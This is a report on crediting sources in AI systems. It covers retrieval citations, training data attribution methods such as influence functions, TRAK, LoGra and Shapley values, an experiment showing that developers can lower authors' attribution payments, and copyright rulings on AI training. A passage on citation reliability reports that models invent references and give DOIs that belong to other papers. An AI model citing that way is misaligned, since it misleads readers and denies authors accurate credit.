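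### How a system attaches a source to a claim

Retrieval can leave a similar record of where text came from. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* describes how Claude's citations work. A program splits the fetched documents into short chunks and gives each an identifier. The model receives these chunks with the user's question. As the model generates the answer, it also outputs the identifiers of chunks that support particular statements, and the program turns them into footnotes with links. If chunk 7 contains the fishing article's paragraph on insurance, a sentence about spreading risk could get a footnote linking to the journal's website.

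Developers can also make the system quote its sources. Claude's optional Citations feature copies the passage directly from the user's document, so the quotation matches the original. Models from the French company Pleias generate the quotation along with the answer, which is more flexible, but the quotation may differ slightly from the source. Even an exact quotation may not support the sentence it is attached to, so a careful reader has to compare the two.

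A footnote shows readers where they can check a statement, which may not be where the model learned it. If the search finds only the later scholar's book, the footnote will cite it, even if the model learned the insurance explanation from the fishing article. *Attribution in the Age of AI* calls this corroboration and distinguishes it from evidence that a source caused the answer.

Researchers can test whether the book affected the answer by removing it from the fetched documents and running the question again. If the model still gives the insurance explanation, and no other fetched document contains it, the explanation must have come from the model's parameters. Testing every passage this way could take hundreds of runs, so methods such as ContextCite and AttriBoT estimate the result from fewer. These methods can show that the book was not needed, but identifying the fishing article would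 require estimating the influence of the training data.

Corroboration is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the explanation is sound, but it doesn't help the historian unless the user opens the book and reads its notes.

### How reliable the citations are

A study led by the AI Disclosures Project, cited by Creative Commons, found that more than 30 percent of responses from leading models with web search gave no attribution. Some of the questions may not have needed a source, so the figure may overstate how often the models failed to give credit.

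Models that answer without searching have often invented their references. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 finding by the developers of OpenScholar that 78 to 90 percent of the papers such models cited did not exist. That figure is now dated, and a system that has retrieved a paper has a real title to cite, but it can still cite the wrong one. COUNTER's *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the "DOI swap", in which an AI tool gives a valid DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that belongs to a different paper. The link works, so software that checks only for broken links will not detect the error.

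AI systems also tend to cite papers that are already famous. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to write research proposals with citations, the models typically cited a few well-known papers. They checked only several cases by hand, so this observation is preliminary. Models citing from parametric memory would be expected to favor famous papers, though, because a famous paper's title appears in thousands of reference lists, while the fishing article's title appears in one. Scholars who copy such references would add to the Matthew effect, in which well-known authors get more credit than they deserve.

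A search can miss the source of an idea too. Gupta and Pruthi gave OpenScholar the proposals in which the original authors had confirmed borrowing from their work. It suggested four or five related papers for each proposal, but included the actual source in only one case. A user might reasonably assume that a list of real and relevant papers gives proper credit, even when it leaves out the paper the idea came from.

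Even a correct link may do little for an author if readers don't follow it. NISO (2026), the standards organisation that Todd Carpenter directs, reports Michelle Urberg and Chris Bendall's observation that search increasingly happens in a "zero-click" environment, where people read the answer without opening its sources. Carpenter, Mellins-Cohen and Westin (2026) likewise note in *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* that a tool can combine findings from many papers without the researcher visiting any of them.

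A news site funded by advertising loses income when a reader doesn't click through to it. A scholar loses less if the answer names them, because the reader at least learns who had the idea. Creative Commons recommends showing a work's title, author, source and licence, but most AI systems show less. When an answer shows only a numbered link, readers who don't click never see the author's name.

### Creative Commons and CC signals

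Creative Commons has become more demanding about credit over the past year. In a March 2026 brief, it distinguished naming the datasets behind a model from naming the sources of an answer. Developers who train on a defined dataset can cite it. A list of millions of web addresses might help other developers but would mean little to most users. Tracing an answer to its source is harder, partly because the same information often appears in many places in the training data. Creative Commons recommended relying on policy and social norms as well as technology, and warned that impractical rules could discourage legitimate reuse.

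Two months later, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) blamed the lack of attribution in language models on developers' design choices. Those choices are hard to reverse in a finished model, so Creative Commons asks for credit when a system retrieves documents, and plans to show how such a system can give it.

Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that CC signals now goes beyond stating authors' preferences, because developers could easily ignore them. The new framework requires attribution, but the requirement would be binding only if a collection's owner had some way to enforce it. Creative Commons is developing a tool that would let libraries, archives and similar institutions set conditions before a company copies a collection in bulk, while exempting uses in the public interest. It planned to start pilots within a year and set out to raise $5 million.

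An institution that controls access has more leverage than one that only asks for credit, because it can refuse a company that will not name its sources. The tool would be less useful for an article that anyone can already download or that is already in a training set. Whoever runs the collection would also handle the negotiation, so the historian would depend on the journal or a library to ask for credit.

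Without something like this, some publishers are restricting reuse by everyone. Creative Commons cites the Association for Computing Machinery, which now recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptation. The licence may deter some AI companies, but it also prevents a teacher from publishing a translation without permission.

### Tracking how AI tools use research

In May 2026, NISO, Cambridge University Press and COUNTER, which sets the rules for how publishers count downloads for libraries, held a workshop on tracking research in AI systems. Nearly three dozen people from libraries, publishers, funders and AI tool developers took part. They set aside credit for what a model learned in training because they considered it too difficult for now. Carpenter and colleagues add that the whole scholarly publishing industry has very little influence over how companies build their models.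 Participants in the Authors Alliance workshop on attribution had reached a similar view in February. Authors Alliance quotes their common refrain, "Inference is the place for solutions, not training," where inference is the stage at which a finished model produces answers.

The May workshop proposed a "minimum provenance payload", a small set of details that would accompany a piece of research whenever a publisher or database supplies it to an AI tool.

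| Detail | What it records | What it would do for the fishing article |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | A DOI or equivalent | Lead to the journal's record of the title and author |
| Content hash | A short code computed from the text | Reveal whether the tool has the published text or a different one |
| Digital signature | A mark that only the publisher can create | Confirm that the text came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it |
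| Location and access time | Where and when the tool obtained the text | Distinguish the journal's website from a copy posted elsewhere |
| Version and component | Which version, and which section, table or figure | Point to the paragraph on insurance and not only to the whole article |

The content hash is meant to catch the DOI swap, because the code for the retrieved text would not match the code for the paper that the DOI identifies. It could not show whether a correctly identified paper supports the claim, so someone would still have to read the paper. Publishers would also have to add these details to their articles. A large publisher could do this automatically, but a small regional journal might never do it.

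COUNTER's role is to count AI tools' use of research. Its code once excluded AI use from usage counts, according to NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026). COUNTER has since published preliminary guidance based on "meaningful use", where a tool uses an article in its final answer and doesn't merely retrieve it. Libraries would get these figures for each article or chapter to help them decide which subscriptions to keep.

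Such counts could also help authors. Nobody knows how often AI tools draw on the fishing article, and a historian who could show 2,000 such uses could mention them in a grant application. But the companies that run the tools would have to report the figures and decide what counts as using an article. If the fetched article merely confirmed what the model would have produced anyway, one company might count it and another might not. The counts would also tempt people to manipulate them, as citation counts have.

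COUNTER says that standards for AI attribution and provenance "don't exist yet". NISO is to define the details that travel with each article, and COUNTER is to develop the counts. Both organisations are small and have warned that they would need more money to work quickly. Neither can force an AI company to take part, so they are relying on companies to want accurate sources for their own products. Regulators have more power to compel companies. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to take steps to credit search content clearly and accurately, and to publish an explanation of its methods.

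## Can a model's output be traced to the works it was trained on?

Training keeps no record of which documents shaped a model's answers, so researchers have to estimate this afterwards with methods called training data attribution. Most of these methods estimate a work's influence, meaning how much an output would have changed if the developer had left that work out of the training data.

The earlier comparison of two models, one trained with the fishing article and one without it, measured influence directly. Counting answers is crude, so researchers usually compare probabilities. Let f(D) be the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on dataset D assigns to an answer. The influence of work z on that answer is f(D) − f(D without z). If the insurance explanation has a probability of 20 percent with the article and 10 percent without it, the influence is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, or about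 0.69. If the probability is 20 percent either way, the influence is zero, however closely the answer resembles the article.

### Why developers can't retrain for every work

Measuring each work's influence on a model exactly requires retraining the model at least once per work. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single pass through a large language model's training data often costs more than $1 million. Developers train on billions of documents, and at that price, testing a million works would cost $1 trillion.

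Even retraining a model without a particular work may not clearly show that work's influence. Training depends on random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly. One article may well have a smaller effect than this random variation, in which case researchers have to train the model many times both with and without the article and average the results.

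Retraining is more practical when the works belong to a few large groups. For *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained a music model 22 times, each time leaving out one musician's catalogue. A language model's training data has far too many authors to retrain the model once for each.

### Estimates from gradients

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of leaving out a work without retraining the model. They start from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Write g_z for the gradient on training work z, and g_q for the gradient on the answer q. The estimate is

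influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move, averaged over the training data. H⁻¹g_z estimates how far the parameters would shift without the work, and multiplying by g_q turns that shift into a change in the loss on the answer.

In a model with one parameter, if the gradient is 2 for the fishing article and 3 for the answer, and H is 4, the influence is 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If H were 12, the influence would be only 0.5. A large H means the other documents hold the parameter firmly in place, so removing one article hardly moves it.

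For a model with 8 billion parameters, each document's gradient takes 16 gigabytes and H has 64 billion billion entries. A method called EK-FAC replaces H with a much smaller approximation, but it must recompute every document's gradient for each new batch of answers. Choe and colleagues calculated that tracing 256 answers from Llama 3 8B through a billion tokens of text this way would take 11,300 hours on one graphics processor. At their price of $4 an hour, that is about $177 per answer.

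TRAK and LoGra save most of this work by compressing the gradients and, in LoGra's case, storing them on disk. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter but roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Training example i then gets the score

φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

where φ_q and φ_i are the compressed gradients, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct output on example i. The factor 1 − p_i shrinks the score of anything the model already predicts well. TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Park and colleagues used it on a language model with 300 million parameters. When Choe and colleagues tried it on models with more than a billion, it ran out of memory.

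Choe and colleagues introduced LoGra, which compresses the signals passing through each layer of the network before combining them into a gradient, so it never has to build the full gradient. On Llama 3 8B, it compared answers with training texts about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. The stored gradients for a billion tokens filled 3.5 terabytes. A large developer could afford to do the same for the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix, which at that rate would cost $1.4 million in computing and fill about 21 petabytes of disk space.

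*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further. It traced 1,000 answers from Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in about 14 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for LoGra. But it searched only examples from the tuning stage, up to 3.8 million of them, and not the main training text.

Speed matters because a payment scheme would have to trace every output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, note that image services charge users 5 to 10 cents per image. One accurate method took two hours to trace a single image through 100,000 training images. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate that method's rankings, and it finds influential images within seconds. Cost is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, at least for a developer willing to pay for the initial processing.

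### Dividing credit between similar works

Even a perfect measure of influence would be a poor basis for payment when two works say the same thing. Suppose A is the fishing article, B is another writer's close retelling of it, and C is a study of the village's boats. Training on A, on B or on both improves a model's answers about the village by 6 points. C adds 3 points whatever else is in the data, so training on all three works improves the answers by 9 points.

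Suppose a model trained on works A, B and C scores 9 points. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the score, because the two cover the same ground, while removing only C lowers it by 3 points. By this leave-one-out rule, A and B have no influence, although removing both would lower the score by 6 points.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result by averaging over every order in which the works could join the training data. There are six possible orders of A, B and C. A adds 6 points in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its value is 3. B also gets 3, for the same reason, and C gets 3 because it always adds 3. The values add up to the full 9 points.

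Leave-one-out and Shapley values are both versions of a general formula that Choe and colleagues give:

value(x) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with x) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other works, v(S) is how well a model trained on S performs, and w(S) is a weight. Leave-one-out gives weight 1 to the set of all the other works and 0 to the rest. The Shapley value gives a set of k works the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, where n is the total number of works.

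Suppose a developer divides $100 in proportion to these values. For comparison, the table includes a rule, modelled on scholarly priority, that gives the earliest work all the credit for what later works repeat.

| Rule | A, the article | B, the retelling | C, the boat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Shapley values | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Priority | $66.67 | $0 | $33.33 |

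Depending on the rule, the historian gets nothing, a third or two-thirds of the money, although every row assumes the same facts about what each work did for the model. Better measurement therefore cannot settle which rule is right. Leave-one-out looks the least fair here because it pays nothing for the most useful material, and adding more retellings would not change that. Shapley values pay the retelling as much as the original, which most scholars would find odd.

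Shapley values also reward copying. If the historian posted a second copy of the article under another title, three near-identical works would share the 6 points. The historian would earn $44.44 from the two copies, and the other writer's share would fall to $22.22. Treating everything by one creator as a single unit, as Zhang and colleagues do with musicians' catalogues, would remove the incentive to post copies, unless people posted them under false names.

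Duplicates also make the estimates less accurate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy in the training text among the reasons attribution methods perform worse. TRAK's averaging helps somewhat, because some of its models will have been trained on the article but not the retelling.

Exact Shapley values take even more computation than leave-one-out because the number of possible training sets grows so quickly. Three works form 8 sets, and 30 works form more than a billion. Researchers can sample some of the sets, though Park and colleagues say that such methods still need thousands of trained models. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, which estimates the values from gradients instead. This takes far less computation, but the values are only approximate.

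### Matching the words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in a model's answer. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does this for the Olmo models, whose training text is public, and shows users the passages that match. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) found only one proposed system that shows similar training passages alongside a model's output, and that system finds only exact matches.

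Text matching doesn't measure influence. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) says attribution seeks "causal influence rather than lexical similarity". Like plagiarism software, a search for exact matches misses reworded ideas, and it may find a stock phrase from the answer on hundreds of pages that didn't influence the answer. But anyone can check a match by reading the two passages, while an author can't check a gradient-based influence score without the model and the data.

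| Method | What it estimates | Main cost | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Influence itself, blurred by random variation | At least one training run per work | Small models such as GPT-2 |
| EK-FAC | Effect of leaving out one work | Recomputing all gradients for each batch of answers | At least 35 billion parameters |
| TRAK | The same, from compressed gradients | Several trained models and a lot of memory | 300 million parameters in Park and colleagues' tests |
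| LoGra | The same, from compressed gradients | Disk space, about 3.5 terabytes per billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model | 70 billion parameters, on tuning examples only |
| Shapley values | Average contribution across all possible training sets | Thousands of trained models, unless estimated from gradients | Small models, if calculated by retraining |
| Text matching | Shared wording | A searchable index of the whole training text | Any size, if the training text is available |

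### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers usually test these estimates with the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues proposed. They train many models on random subsets of the data and measure how likely each model is to produce a given answer. For each subset, they also add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict that result. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

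On GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues report scores of 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for their own method and 0.31 for LoGra. Comparing the model's internal representations of two texts scored 0.01, so resemblance was almost useless as a guide to influence. Removing one example at a time is a more relevant test for an author. Li and colleagues did this for 50 examples in a set of 1,024, repeating each removal with 50 random seeds. The correlation was 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for LoGra. These estimates are clearly better than chance, but they would often rank two authors in the wrong order.

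Such checks are rare for larger models, because the methods are meant to avoid retraining. For Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues instead tested whether one more training step on the top-scoring examples made the answer more likely. They also had another AI model rate how relevant the top example was to the answer, and the ratings averaged 2.9 out of 5. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data.

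Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the texts from which a model learned a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained the pattern or supported the fact. When only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

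The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35 percent mentioned both names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one name.

This is partly because models don't learn facts only from the sentences that state them. More than half of the facts the full models had learned survived the removal of the supporting sentences. A sentence that mentions only Paris may have made the right answer more likely, so its high score isn't necessarily a mistake. But a scheme based on these scores would often pay people who had mentioned Paris instead of the person who reported the fact. This is a serious weakness for the historian, whose contribution is one distinctive idea.

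Different attribution methods also give different scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of leaving out each musician's catalogue. Two methods for audio, EK-FAC and a version of TRAK, ranked musicians about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. For a model that writes melodies and harmonies as symbols, the scores from LoGra and TRAK differed in scale by a factor of about 10 trillion.

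If the scores are too high or too low by the same factor for everyone, payments don't change when the developer divides a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, but they can be far off when each point earns a set royalty. Scores that move in the opposite direction from a catalogue's real effect distort payments under both schemes. EK-FAC's scores tended to do this for 6 of the 22 musicians, and the TRAK version's for 3. Zhang and colleagues concluded that at most one of the 22 had scores precise enough to justify royalties over a fixed fee.

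### How further training can cut authors' pay

Payments based on a noisy estimate will be too high for some authors and too low for others, but a developer that controls the model may be able to push the errors in its own favour. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FU-AUTHOR*, using a model with 11 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time. They trained it on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of copyright-free works. They treated 5 of the books as free to the developer and the other 15 as eligible for payment, and repeated this with five different divisions of the books.

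At each of 1,000 points in the model's output, the researchers found the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores and divided a dollar equally among them. At first, the 15 books earned 72 cents of each dollar, close to the 75 cents they would have earned if every book had earned the same.

Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on the authors' books. In some runs they also made it unlearn the free books by adjusting its parameters so that it predicted those books worse. The table shows the authors' share of each dollar. Style match is how often GPT-4o chose the book that had supplied the prompt when asked which of the 20 books a passage sounded like. Accuracy is how often the model correctly predicted the next token in held-out text from the authors' books.

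| Further training | Style match | Accuracy | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .674 | .681 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| On the authors' books | .824 | .605 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| The same, with weak unlearning of the free books | .792 | .580 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| The same, with strong unlearning of the free books | .821 | .484 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The authors' pay fell even as the model's output became more recognisably theirs. This is probably because a model's gradient on a text shrinks as it learns to predict the text better. The factor 1 − p_i in TRAK's formula shrinks too. If further training raises the probability of the correct character from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score falls to a fifth of what it was if nothing else changes. As the model unlearns the free books, their gradients grow, and they take places among the 1,000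 paid examples that the authors' books used to hold.

Choe and colleagues had already noticed that texts with unusually large gradients often scored as the most valuable, and they adjusted LoGra's scores to reduce the problem. Scaling every gradient to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, should also make this kind of manipulation harder. But it gives very short texts more weight, so fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." appeared among the most influential sentences.

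Most of the fall to 26 cents came from the unlearning. Further training on the authors' books, which a developer might do for good reasons, cut their share by only 9 percent under TRAK and 7 percent under LoGra. Keating and colleagues call unlearning an ordinary technique too, but a company would have less reason to make its model worse at predicting books it can use for free. The strongest version also reduced accuracy on the authors' books by more than a quarter, a loss that a company selling a model would hardly accept to save on royalties.

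The claim that the model kept its value therefore rests mostly on GPT-4o's judgement of style, which shows that the output was recognisable but not that it was good. Keating and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, meaning that it learned the training passages too closely to do well on new ones. Such a model could easily produce text that is closer in style to a particular book but worse written.

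The experiment shows that scores from two leading methods can fall while a model draws more on an author's style. The developer needed no access to the scoring method and didn't alter the authors' books. But the model had 11 million parameters and was trained on 20 books, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model, which has thousands of times as many parameters and far more training data. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and they don't claim that every payment scheme based on attribution has this flaw. A scheme's designers could reasonably require a test for it before using the scores to set payments.

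### Choosing a method to suit its purpose

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single method can serve everyone, because people want different things from attribution, such as money, a citation or a way to check a claim. In their three-step framework, the people affected first identify one another and the use of AI in question, such as fact-checking or help with fiction. They then negotiate what attribution should achieve. Finally, they decide what needs a credit, how to establish the link to a source, and which sources to show first.

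The framework offers three grounds for giving credit. The first is similarity between the output and an existing work. The second is the work's influence on the model, which the gradient methods estimate. The third is the developer's use of the work, even if it had no detectable effect on the answer. This third ground is the easiest to apply because it requires only an accurate list of the training data. It might satisfy the owner of a free dataset who wants public acknowledgement, but it would not show a reader where a particular claim came from.

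When too many sources qualify, Wührl and colleagues suggest favouring rare ideas over common ones and earlier works over later ones. They would also give more weight to a source if the new text uses the borrowed element in a similar context, and choose at random among any sources that remain. Favouring earlier works would discourage people from making copies to collect credit, as they can under Shapley values.

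For the historian of the fishing village, tracing by similarity would probably work better than tracing by influence. The later scholar's book contains the same explanation, so leaving the historian's article out of training might not change the model's output, but a search for the earliest work with that idea would still lead to the historian. The search would have to recognise the idea in different words, though. Wührl and colleagues say that most research on text similarity has measured general resemblance, not the specific kinds that matter to a particular group of authors.

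Wührl and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imagined writing assistant. Everyone whose work is in the training data gets a share of a licence fee and a place on a public list. If the assistant suggests an unusual plot turn that resembles one in a published story, it shows the writer an alert with the author's name. The author earns a tiny payment for the alert and a larger one if the writer uses the idea. Grammar corrections trigger no payment. The software keeps a record that the writer can use to show how much of the text came from the assistant. Wührl and colleagues call this a "moonshot" because nobody yet has a way to match plots and characters that is precise and efficient enough. They also expect the payments to make the service more expensive.

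The framework also depends on developers agreeing to negotiate and to open their training data. Wührl and colleagues accept that any settlement may reflect the parties' power as well as their interests, and that users, the largest group, are also the least organised. They compare the process to the history of labour rights, in which workers won better terms through decades of collective action and still have to defend them.

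## What credit and permission does the law require?

Authors can bargain with AI developers only over what the law lets them withhold or sue for. Most countries give them rights over copying but very little right to credit. A court could find that a developer copied the fishing article unlawfully and order it to pay damages without requiring it to name the historian. Most AI lawsuits therefore concern permission. The few about credit mostly rely on a US ban on removing copyright information.

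### The four factors of fair use

A developer that copies protected works without permission in the United States usually relies on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that judges consider. The first is the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. The second is the kind of work, because copyright protects novels more strongly than factual writing. Judges also compare the amount copied with what the purpose required. Finally, they consider harm to the market for the work, including markets its owner could reasonably enter.

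Judges weigh the factors together instead of counting how many favor each side. A company that trained a commercial model on the fishing article would have copied all of it, which usually counts against fair use, but it would have copied a factual work for a new purpose. The journal would also struggle to prove that it lost sales. An American journal would have to register the article with the U.S. Copyright Office before it could sue for infringement.

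### Two rulings on training chatbots

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge Alsup applied the fair use factors separately to each kind of copy. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative and nobody had accused Anthropic of giving users infringing text. Scanning the print books it had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. He held that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial, so an appeals court is unlikely to review his ruling on training in that case.

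Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm authors' sales. The model might reproduce their books, but Meta's model reproduced very little of them. Authors might lose fees for training licences, but he thought the law did not entitle them to those fees. Finally, the model might flood the market with competing books, which he called market dilution. He expected this harm to defeat fair use in many cases, but the authors had offered no useful evidence of it. The thirteen authors had not sued on behalf of a class, so others remain free to sue with better evidence.

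Counting lost licence fees as harm can be circular, because a rightsholder loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the judge has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them for this reason or a similar one. But in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court for New York did count lost fees when a Texaco scientist photocopied articles from a chemistry journal. Publishers already sold such permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, so a market for it existed. The more training licences developers buy, the easier it becomes for rightsholders to make the same argument about AI. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted a version of this argument in its May 2025 report.

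### The first appeals court decision

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the case was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. The dispute was over the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A headnote is a short summary of one point of law, written by Westlaw's editors and linked to the passage it summarises.

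Ross paid LegalEase for about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The memo writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. The passage they labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Westlaw's editors had in effect supplied both the question and the answer. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the court's wording, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

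The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

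The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further on licensing. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, he found that the factors for purpose and market harm favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as to Westlaw. On appeal, Thomson Reuters again argued that Ross had damaged an emerging licensing market, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee. But in introducing the decision, Montgomery-Reeves gave Ross's direct competition for a similar purpose as the reason, and that reason would apply even if nobody sold training licences. The appeal decision therefore supports a general right to training fees less strongly than Bibas's ruling did.

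| Factor | *Bartz*, training copies | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Kind of work | For the authors | For the authors | For Ross |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Ross |
| Market harm | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence | For Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Unfair, upheld on appeal |

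Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for getting "merger" wrong and doing a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect words that are almost the only way to express an idea, because protecting them would give their owner the idea too. There are few ways to state a rule of law in one sentence, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarising. But the Third Circuit's decision concerned headnotes that differed noticeably from the opinions, so there was more than one way to state the point. Whether there were enough ways to avoid merger is a closer question than the court's phrase "ordinary copyright case" suggests.

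Others object to the ruling on transformation. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) thought Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the copying behind Google Books and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Other courts had accepted both as fair, although the companies copied whole works, because they used the copies to build a tool and not to substitute for the originals. Similarly, Ross's users never saw the headnotes it had copied. The best answer is that Ross competed with the works it copied, whereas Google Books and Turnitin did not.

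Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) defends the decision in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* and expects its reasoning to matter for chatbots. Developers can no longer assume that training is fair use whenever the public never sees the copies. But Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross's system was not generative, since it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Jahner (2026) adds in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that legal summaries are less creative than most of the works in the chatbot cases and that Ross competed more directly with its source. The ruling is therefore more useful to a newspaper whose readers turn to a chatbot for news than to a novelist or the historian of the fishing village.

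### New York Times v. OpenAI

*The New York Times* filed that newspaper case against OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers have joined it in litigation over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the New York judge to decide without a trial, and the judge had not ruled by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The *Texaco* decision on licence fees binds the New York court, while the Californian rulings and *Ross* do not.

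The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in its copyright case with the *New York Times*. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the department told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad infringement liability. *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it also warned that a victory for the *Times* could threaten national security and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. National security isn't one of the four fair use factors, though a judge may consider other matters. The department's filing doesn't bind the court.

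OpenAI has selected and published excerpts from 20 briefs that support it, including ones from library associations, EFF and Authors Alliance. It included none from briefs supporting the publishers, and it left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supported neither side. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agreed that training the models was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the judge accepts that distinction, publishers could lose their claim over training but still charge for retrieval.

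### Europe's exception for data mining

European law has no general defence like fair use. Copying without permission is unlawful unless a specific exception applies, and the main exceptions for AI are in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. They cover text and data mining, defined as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine such works for any purpose, including commercial use, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

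For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. A journal might use a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that should stay away from its website. The file doesn't cover copies of the article that someone posts elsewhere. Only the rightsholder can opt out, so if the publisher owns the copyright, the historian could not do so without the publisher. Opting out also doesn't prevent a university from mining the article for research.

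The form an opt-out must take has also been disputed. A photographer sued LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled links to images and their descriptions for AI training. The agency that hosted his photograph had banned automated programs in its terms of use, which were written in ordinary English. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against him, partly because he had not shown that software could interpret such a ban when LAION copied the image in 2021. Software can now interpret ordinary English, so the same wording might count as machine-readable for newer copying.

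### GEMA v. OpenAI

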